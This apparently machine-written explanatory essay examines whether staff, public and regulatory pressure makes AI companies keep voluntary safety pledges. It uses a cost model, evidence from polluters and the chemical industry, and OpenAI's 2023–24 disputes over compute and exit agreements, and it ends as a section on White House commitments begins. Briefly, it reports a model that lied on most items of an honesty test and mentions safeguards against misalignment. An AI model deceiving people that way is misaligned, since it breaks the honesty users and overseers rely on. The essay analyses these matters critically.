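# Reputational, employee and regulatory pressure as informal enforcement of AI safety pledges

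## How a pledge could bind without a court

A safety pledge is a public written promise by an AI company to do, disclose or refrain from something for the sake of safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers have made many of these promises since 2023, when the White House secured a first round of voluntary commitments. Some cover testing, others cover what a company will publish, and a few would require it to stop work on a model. Most cannot be enforced in court, and a company that breaks one has usually broken no law.

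The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies accepted in May 2024, contains two kinds of pledge. The first is a disclosure pledge. Each signatory agreed to publish an account of how it would measure its models' risks, and to release details of its danger thresholds before a further summit in France in early 2025, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. The second is a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or deploying models when safeguards fall short of a stated standard. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the signatories' commitment to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

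An outsider can check a disclosure pledge of this kind by comparing the publication date with the deadline. Brittney Gallagher's 2026 essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on tracking by the watchdog group The Midas Project, reports that xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version only in August, six months after the deadline. A pause pledge is much harder to check, because the company itself designs and runs the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

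A safety framework is a document in which a company states its danger thresholds and the safeguards each requires. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. If the result crosses a threshold, the company must have the safeguards that threshold requires in place before it goes further.

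### The argument and its opponents

Informal enforcement is the pressure that staff, customers, the press or officials put on a company that breaks a pledge it has no legal duty to keep. The strongest argument that such pressure binds companies is that a written promise lets outsiders prove a breach. Outsiders may dislike any company's decision to shorten its safety testing, but if the company made a written promise, they can also show that it did less than it said it would. Employees who took their jobs partly because of the promise then have a grievance, customers have reason to doubt the company's other assurances, and officials who held back from regulating because of the promise have reason to regulate. On this argument, the company's leaders don't have to be virtuous for the pledge to bind them, as long as they foresee these reactions.

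Keeping a promise for a year or two also changes the company. It hires people to run the tests, writes the tests into its release schedule and trains managers to wait for the results. Undoing these changes takes time and causes arguments, even if nobody outside the company hears about it.

A reader's comment on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* gives several reasons why a company may find it hard to abandon a voluntary commitment. The commenter, who claimed some experience of thinking about such commitments in other industries, wrote that the company would look hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own employees. It might also be liable for deceptive advertising if it had used the safety practice to sell a product, and for misleading shareholders if it were publicly traded. The commenter added that large organisations find it easy to create teams and procedures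 but much harder to change them. Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, also argues that pledges put companies' reputations at stake. It says companies take this seriously because backsliding can bring public outrage and government action, provided that governments and people are paying attention.

The newsletter itself takes the opposite view. The Center for AI Safety argues that companies can violate these policies "without serious repercussions", and that the pursuit of profit will weaken good intentions. It cites former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who concluded from their time on the board that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht went further in July 2024, writing in a passage Gallagher quotes that such policies "can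 and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argue that training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who provide the money will not tolerate promises that cut into returns, so even a company founded for safety has to act like a profit-maximiser to stay competitive.

Hermle and Leicht's point deserves more weight than the general complaint about greed because it identifies people who would punish a company for *keeping* its word. An investor can withhold the next round of funding, a threat at least as concrete as a week of bad press. Still, the two camps disagree mainly about whether the harm a company suffers for breaking a pledge is large enough, and likely enough, to outweigh what it gains. Wildeford concedes that companies can withdraw from commitments with little immediate penalty if nobody works to hold them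 to account, and the Center for AI Safety counts safety frameworks as one useful layer of defence among several.

### Who has to notice and who has to act

A company that breaks a pledge can face pressure from its staff, a loss of public trust and action by regulators. Each of these requires someone to learn that the pledge was broken and someone to act on it.

The staff who train a model, test it and prepare its release are usually the first to know whether the promised tests took place, often well before outsiders. The company comes under pressure only if enough of them refuse work, protest together or resign, or if candidates it wants to hire turn it down. It then loses research time and know-how, some of which goes to competitors, and pays more to find replacements. Getting people to act on what they know is difficult. Employees who own shares lose money if a scandal lowers the company's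 value. Specialists may have only a handful of other places to do the same work, and those employers may have promised less.

Public trust matters only if a journalist, a watchdog or an independent analyst compares the framework with what the company did, which can take patient work. Gallagher gives an example from February 2026. In its framework, Google promises fresh evaluations after a material increase in a model's performance. Google then updated its "Deep Think" reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations covered it, and later added that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, from which Gallagher infers that the public had been using an unannounced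 model for seven days. Few customers would follow such a story to its end, and the company loses sales only if some of them care enough to switch suppliers.

Courts can still enforce a pledge indirectly. A company may have no duty to keep a pledge but still have a duty not to deceive buyers about it. Wildeford adds that in negligence cases, courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do, so a practice that began as a voluntary pledge can become the legal standard of care. Both routes are slow because they need a plaintiff, and a negligence claim also needs an injury.

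Regulators can learn of a broken pledge from the press, employees or their own technical staff. An official with some discretion must then choose to use it against the company. The company loses regulatory goodwill, meaning officials' readiness to grant it permissions, contracts or light treatment because they trust it. This can cost the company a lot of money where a government is a major customer or must approve a transaction. But an official who wants faster AI development may not regard a weakened pledge as an offence. And if the government responds with a new law, that law applies to the whole industry, so the company that broke its pledge bears only part of the burden and may even be glad that its rivals face the same rule.

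### The condition for keeping a pledge

These losses fit into one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a breach comes to light. Let *S*, *C* and *R* be what the company would then lose in staff, customers and regulatory treatment, and let *G* be what it gains by breaking the pledge. A company that cares only about its own value keeps the pledge when

*p* × (*S* + *C* + *R*) > *G*

In this example, all figures are invented. A firm is worth $1,000bn, and its pledge requires a delay that would cost it $20bn. If it broke the pledge and outsiders found out, the reaction of staff would cost it $50bn, that of customers $20bn and that of regulators $50bn, a total of $120bn, or 12% of its value. The chance of exposure is one half, so the expected loss from breaking the pledge is $60bn. This is more than the delay would cost, so the firm accepts the delay.

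The margin can disappear in several ways. If the delay costs $20bn, the firm keeps its pledge only while the chance of exposure stays above one in six. If that chance is fixed at one half, the firm breaks the pledge once the delay costs more than $60bn. The example also assumes that exposure always leads to punishment. If staff, customers and officials who learn of a breach respond only one time in three, the expected loss drops to $20bn, which equals the cost of the delay, and the firm is indifferent between keeping the pledge and breaking it.

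Internal routines lower *G*, on the right-hand side, because a firm gains less from dropping its tests if it must first dismantle a testing team and rebuild its release schedule. Competition raises *G*. Wildeford describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. A firm that delays a release loses little ground if its rivals observe similar pledges, but a great deal if they do not.

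Executives have to guess at all of these quantities. Those who have seen a competitor break a pledge and suffer little for it will guess low, so the first unpunished breach in an industry probably does more damage than later ones.

All of this applies to ordinary times. *G* could be much larger near the research-automation threshold, the point at which AI systems can do most of the work of AI research with little human help, because a lead of a few months might then outweigh all the ordinary penalties combined.

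### Breach, revision and narrow reading

A company that finds a pledge too burdensome has three ways out. It can breach the pledge by acting against the current text, revise the text before acting, or read the text narrowly and claim that some weaker act satisfies it. Gallagher sorts recent cases in much the same way, into ignoring, changing and evading the rules.

Gallagher's example of a company ignoring its pledge is xAI. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher rejects that answer and points out that a model that acts on its own in software may be more dangerous. It seems fairer to call the episode a breach than a narrow reading of the rule, because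 the rule as she reports it contained no exception for coding models.

A clearer example of a narrow reading came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found no ambiguity in the wording. There was no independent body to settle the dispute before release.

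A company can escape a pledge by revising it, as Google did over several years in a field close to AI safety. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract known as Project Maven, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford traces the company's retreat from that commitment through a $1.2bn contract with Israel in 2021 to the commitment's formal removal in 2025. Anthropic also escaped its pause pledge by revising it, in February 2026.

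Breaching a pledge, openly revising it and reading it narrowly carry different risks for a company. A breach may stay hidden, but it looks dishonest if it is discovered. A revision is public, but the company can explain its reasons and nobody can accuse it of lying about its current rules. A narrow reading keeps the promise on paper, and most people lose interest when critics have to argue about wording. Suppose an open revision would cost the invented firm a certain $15bn. The firm would not breach the pledge, because the expected loss is $60bn, but it would rewrite it, because $15bn is less than the $20bn cost of delay. Informal enforcement that is strong enough to prevent breaches may therefore not prevent revisions.

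### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), named two ways a dissatisfied member of an organisation can respond, which are leaving ("exit") and protesting from inside ("voice"). The two can support each other. Managers take a complaint more seriously when the employee could easily find another job, and a resignation has more effect when the person leaving explains it.

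Hirschman also saw how exit could undermine voice. The members who care most about a decline are often the first to leave, and they would have complained most persistently. When a public school gets worse, the parents most concerned with education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the parents who would have pressed it to improve.

Suppose an AI company's management weakens a pledge and the employees most worried about safety resign. Those who stay are on average less worried, and their new colleagues accepted the weaker pledge when they joined, so the next change meets less resistance. A wave of departures can therefore punish a company while making its later pledges easier to loosen. Leavers can offset this effect by resigning in large enough numbers to stop work, or by telling the press and officials what they know, which gives them a kind of voice from outside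 the company.

Employee protest also has limits. Google employees won a commitment on weapons in 2018 by protesting, but the company dismissed employees who protested against a later contract with Israel.

### Evidence from polluters and chemical firms

Pollution is a useful comparison for judging whether reputation disciplines companies in practice, because its victims are seldom the polluter's customers. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) describes an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but the customers receive the same plating as before and have no direct reason to buy less of it. A firm that defrauds its customers, by contrast, loses their business.

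Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) tested this on a larger sample in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. A summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, gives the design and the numbers. They collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured how far each company's shares moved, relative to their normal movement, in the two days around the first press report. They then compared the loss with the legal penalties, which they could document in 148 cases. Any loss beyond the legal penalty would reflect damage to the company's reputation.

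Companies' share values fell by 1.69% on average when an alleged environmental violation was first reported. But in the cases with penalty data, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value and the loss in share value averaged only 0.62%, which left no loss to attribute to reputation. Excluding cases that first became news at settlement raised the reputational part to about a fifth of the loss, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and again found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in more recent data. For accounting fraud, by contrast, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* puts the loss of reputation at more than seven and a half times the legal penalty.

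A broken safety pledge resembles both pollution and fraud. Most of the people a dangerous model might harm have no dealings with the company, like the fishermen, and customers have little reason to leave if their chatbot works as well as ever, which suggests that *C* is small. Employees, though, do deal with the company. If some of them took the job because of the pledge, the company has misled them somewhat as a fraudulent firm misleads its buyers, and *S* could be substantial. The pollution studies cannot settle this, because two-day share price changes reflect a slow loss of staff or goodwill only if investors foresee it. But they are evidence against any version of the argument that relies only on public disapproval.

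The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was closer to a safety pledge. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India released gas that killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's American trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, with ten principles and six codes of practice that every member had to adopt. The codes prescribed procedures but let each firm set its own targets. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms graded their own progress, no outside party had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

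King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), asked whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used federally required emissions reports covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and sector would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from that estimate. Then they compared members' yearly improvement with that of non-members.

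Members improved more slowly than their peers. They had also been dirtier when the programme began, which fits the suspicion that some firms joined to deflect criticism. The finding of slower progress is uncertain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, and members may have reported their emissions more scrupulously. King and Lenox did not find that membership helped under either method.

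Yet the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox credited public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). So outside pressure may well have led chemical firms to cut emissions, while the pledge added nothing that King and Lenox could detect. They suggest that a common code can hide bad performers by making them look like good ones to people who might otherwise single them out.

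King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that, according to the scholar Joseph Rees, greatly reduced the risk of accidents at American reactors. The institute had few members and the backing of a federal regulator. It twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", whether officials, independent certifiers or the press. Responsible Care later moved in that direction. By 2002, more than a decade after making the pledge, the chemical industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. Outside criticism helped bring about the change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King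 cites a federal report that gave his and Lenox's research a direct part in the programme's improvement.

King and Lenox could detect the shortfall only because the law required every plant to report its emissions. The nearest substitute for such reporting on an AI company's inner workings would be an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. Without that access, *p* depends largely on what employees are willing to reveal.

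Seven episodes between 2023 and late 2026 can be used to test informal enforcement on AI companies, and the same four questions apply to each. What exactly did the company promise? Did it keep the promise, breach it, revise it or read it narrowly? Who penalized the company, and how severely? And what did the company do next?

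## OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024: a revolt for the chief executive and resignations over safety

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the commercial subsidiary that built and sold its models. The board's job was to put the organisation's mission of AI that benefits all of humanity ahead of profit. Employees put serious pressure on the company twice in about six months. In November 2023 nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. In May 2024 the two leaders of a safety team resigned. One of them complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, which OpenAI had promised less than a year earlier. The company dissolved the team.

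### The revolt of November 2023

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. It claimed that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to OODA Loop, investors including Microsoft objected and the directors then seemed open to taking Altman back, but on Sunday night they told staff that he would not return.

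On Monday employees sent the board a letter saying they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary run by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They said they would do so "imminently" unless every director stepped down and the two men returned. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reports more than 650 signatures by 11.45 in the morning and more than 737 by seven in the evening. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back within days, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board.

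A company can replace a tenth of its staff, but OpenAI could not have replaced the 97% who signed the letter. The directors also could not single anyone out for punishment with so many signatures. Each new one made signing safer for the next person, which helps to explain why the number rose so fast.

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had also assured the signatories that it had jobs for all of them, so an employee who carried out the threat would have kept the same boss, the same colleagues and much the same work. Microsoft could accept either outcome. It had signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, and the other investors were pressing for his return.

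Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter, whatever they thought of Altman. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not, in practice, make the dismissal last. One researcher wrote, in a post quoted by The Guardian, that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". The signatories alleged that the board had told OpenAI's leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position is defensible for a board whose duty was to the mission and not to shareholders, but OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work. The same people would have built similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board had any authority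 over them.

The board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour, and it did not accuse him of breaking any safety pledge. The signatories accused the directors of lacking care for the mission, so the revolt should not be read as a vote against safety. Still, the employees defeated the one body at OpenAI that was supposed to be able to put the mission before profit. Staff pressure can enforce a safety pledge only if enough of the staff want the pledge kept.

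In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI is hopeful about the power employees have over AI laboratories. An experienced AI technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model. Doctorates take years to earn, so a laboratory that loses such people cannot quickly replace them, and he cites the November revolt as evidence of their power. He also admits that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a dangerous model, that executives control the budgets, and that when dissatisfied people resign, others take their place, "often with similar ideas".

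The fear of losing staff can influence a company without any public revolt. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, discussed in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, drew on interviews with more than a hundred people closely connected to Altman. According to the investigation, executives in OpenAI's earlier years discussed playing world powers against one another to raise money, but dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. A former colleague recalled that the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the theory that executives foresee departures and act to avoid them.

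### The promise of computing power

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, four months before the revolt. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The team planned to build an AI system that could do this research itself, and to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models. Such work needs a lot of compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips.

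In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged that during the following four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

The announcement also invited machine-learning researchers to apply for jobs, and Leike told his Twitter followers that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The promised compute was therefore part of what OpenAI offered recruits.

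The phrase "secured to date" limited the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had or had contracted for in July 2023. If the company's capacity later grew fivefold, a fifth of the original amount would be only 4% of the new total. The timing was also unclear. One person familiar with the team's work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year adding up to 20%, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the last. If most of the compute was to come at the end, no outsider could have proved a breach before July 2027.

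Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023 in its first ten months, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Instead, the team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

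These sources all stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares or both. But there were several of them, they agreed on the main point, and Leike confirmed part of it under his own name. Their account rules out the most generous reading of the pledge, 20% in every year, but does not by itself rule out 5% a year. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary that does not specify what total this is a percentage of. If the total is OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, the team received less than even a steady 5% a year.

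The November revolt may have made the shortage worse, because by winning Altman's return the staff also removed Sutskever, the pledge's most powerful advocate. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to dismiss Altman and had told him the news. He then wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in it, lost his board seat and never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties grew after Altman came back, while another said they had existed from the beginning. The sources agreed that Sutskever was the only member with enough standing inside the company to argue successfully for the team's compute.

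### The resignations of May 2024

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work at the company. At least six more safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

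Altman and Brockman responded in a joint post, thanking Leike and writing that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured rigorous testing of the models under development over theoretical work on future ones. They did not say how much compute the team had received.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for the reorganisation. It said that it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes took the idea seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work next to the people building a model may well influence it more than a separate team can. But this argument only concerns where the researchers work, and OpenAI could have moved all 25 of them and still published how much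 of the promised compute it had spent.

OpenAI addressed the pledge only when officials asked. In July 2024 five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman and first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20% commitment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that it would, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The next day Altman posted that "as we said last july" the company was committed to devoting at least 20% to safety "across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV. His version of the promise differs from the original in every part.

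| | July 2023 | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% of the compute secured by that date | At least 20% of "the computing resources" |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | Safety efforts in general |
| Recipients | Chiefly the Superalignment team, with contributions from others | The entire company |
| Period | Four years | "Multiple years" |

OpenAI was right that it had never promised the compute to one team alone, but the change of purpose is harder to defend. In July 2023 the company wrote that the new team's work came "in addition to existing work at OpenAI" on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. A year later it could count that existing work towards the 20%. This narrow reading of the pledge gave outsiders even less to check, since a company can describe almost any spending as a safety effort.

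### The price of speaking

While the team was breaking up, Vox reported why former employees had said so little. OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. At a fast-growing company, that could be most of what an employee owned.

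According to Gizmodo, OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days, and in some cases only a week, to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Most signed. Vox found that when one man declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his stake in the private company and warned instead that it could bar him from selling it, which would leave the stake worth little to him.

Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the clause itself, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", in a post quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, according to a leaked message that the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox. Vox then published company documents on the equity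 terms with Altman's and Kwon's signatures, which don't prove that either man read every line but make it harder for them to claim they didn't know the terms.

The dispute over what Altman knew continued long after the terms ended. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit practices, Fortune (2025) reported. By then Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and he made the allegation in support of one side in the lawsuit.

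On 23 May, about a week after Vox's first report, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the company said it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. It would also remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" that it was only now changing the language. The release did not cover people whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering a majority of past employees.

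The timing is good evidence that public exposure led OpenAI to act. By Kwon's own account, people at the company knew about the provision for several weeks before the public did, but they did not tell former employees that they were free of it until the press had reported it. The terms had also helped to hide other broken promises, since an employee who would lose a lot of money by speaking out is unlikely to reveal that a safety team never got the compute it was promised.

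### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than they are required to disclose, and that without effective government oversight their staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried staff were not illegal. Legislators later began to close this gap.

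They asked companies to accept four principles. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, nor should it punish such criticism by withholding money a person has earned. It should set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It should support a culture of open criticism, in public if need be, as long as people protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

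OpenAI replied that it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems". The letter made no specific accusation against the company. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the accompanying newspaper coverage. Kokotajlo had said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer offered the charitable explanation that the signatories' agreements with OpenAI still forbade them to say more. By June OpenAI had conceded much of the letter's first principle by withdrawing the exit terms, but ordinary confidentiality agreements remained in force.

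The exit terms, unlike the compute pledge, may have been illegal. Federal rules bar companies from using agreements that discourage people from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the agency, then sent its chair a letter on 1 July 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress and made it public on 13 July.

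*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), from the whistleblowers' law firm, KKC, lists the allegations. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves secret, and give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, make the company tell all past and present staff of their right to report, fine it for each improper agreement, and have it correct its "culture of secrecy". These are one side's claims, but the whistleblowers could support them by producing the contracts. OpenAI told the Post that its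 whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already dropped the non-disparagement terms.

Members of Congress took up the matter during the summer. In a letter to Altman about the clauses, Warren and Trahan (2024) described the open letter as an announcement that its signatories had lost confidence in OpenAI, but it contains no such sentence and its criticism is of AI companies in general. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts, for every request since 2023 by an employee to disclose information to federal authorities, and for the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation. He also cited employees who had told the Post that the company "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o, a model released that May, to meet a launch date. Kwon repeated in his letter of 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual.

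### Why OpenAI withdrew the secrecy terms but did not repair the pledge

OpenAI gave up the exit terms within about a week of their exposure. More than two months after the reports about compute, it had only restated its promise, without giving figures. Much of the difference comes from what OpenAI had to give up in each case. Dropping the exit terms meant surrendering a threat to cancel vested equity, which the company said it had never carried out. Chips were scarce and expensive, and other teams could not use the ones assigned to Superalignment. OpenAI gained little from keeping the secrecy terms once everyone knew about them, but it gained a lot from holding back compute, and that gain grew with every new model.

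The interests of the other employees probably mattered too. The exit terms threatened everyone who held equity, including people with no interest in safety research, and the revolt six months earlier had shown what OpenAI's staff could do when nearly all of them wanted the same thing. The Superalignment team had about 25 members, roughly 3% of the workforce at the time of the revolt. Their colleagues competed with them for the same chips, so honouring the compute pledge would have made work harder for many of the researchers whose departure management had most reason to fear.

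The complaints about the exit contracts and the compute pledge also required different kinds of proof. A journalist could print an exit letter signed by an executive, and a former employee could confirm that the company had backed down by reading the memo addressed to him. Nobody outside OpenAI could measure the team's share of compute, and even people inside had no agreed way to calculate it. OpenAI could therefore say it was keeping the pledge, but it could not plausibly deny the wording of a contract that Vox had published. The contracts also exposed OpenAI to a possible federal penalty, though it had begun to withdraw the terms before the complaint to federal regulators became public.

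### What the episode cost

OpenAI's user numbers and valuation kept growing through the scandal. The company reported about 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024, after the resignations, the articles about the exit terms and the senators' letters. Investors put in $6.6bn in October 2024 at a valuation of $157bn, up from $86bn in the employee share sale. OpenAI might have grown faster without the scandal, but any loss was too small to show in these numbers. The pressure from Congress took up executives' time and obliged them to answer questions in writing, and the public learned of the company's new reading of the pledge from those answers.

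The loss of staff was more serious. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. Later in 2024 OpenAI lost John Schulman, another co-founder, Lilian Weng, who led safety work, and Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for highly capable AI. Schulman and Weng eventually joined a company started by Murati, who had left abruptly during the October fundraising. These departures should not all be counted as penalties for a broken pledge, because people also leave successful companies to start their own, and Kahn's sources named Murati among those who had refused the safety team its compute.

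OpenAI could still hire, and the money it raised helped it outbid others for researchers. The hardest people to replace were probably senior staff who cared about safety and whom Altman had reason to listen to. When they resigned, the public learned about the missing compute, but fewer people remained inside OpenAI who could ask for it.

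## Disclosure pledges before and after they became law

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a report, but they could not measure how much computing power OpenAI's safety team received. In 2023, AI companies promised the US government that they would publish safety information about their new models. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to do so, which makes it possible to compare the same kind of promise with and without a legal penalty.

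### The White House commitments

Seven companies accepted the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September version of *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises, which cover testing models, sharing information about risks, securing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), rewarding outsiders who find flaws, labeling AI-generated images and sound, reporting publicly, researching social risks, and working on problems such as disease and climate change.

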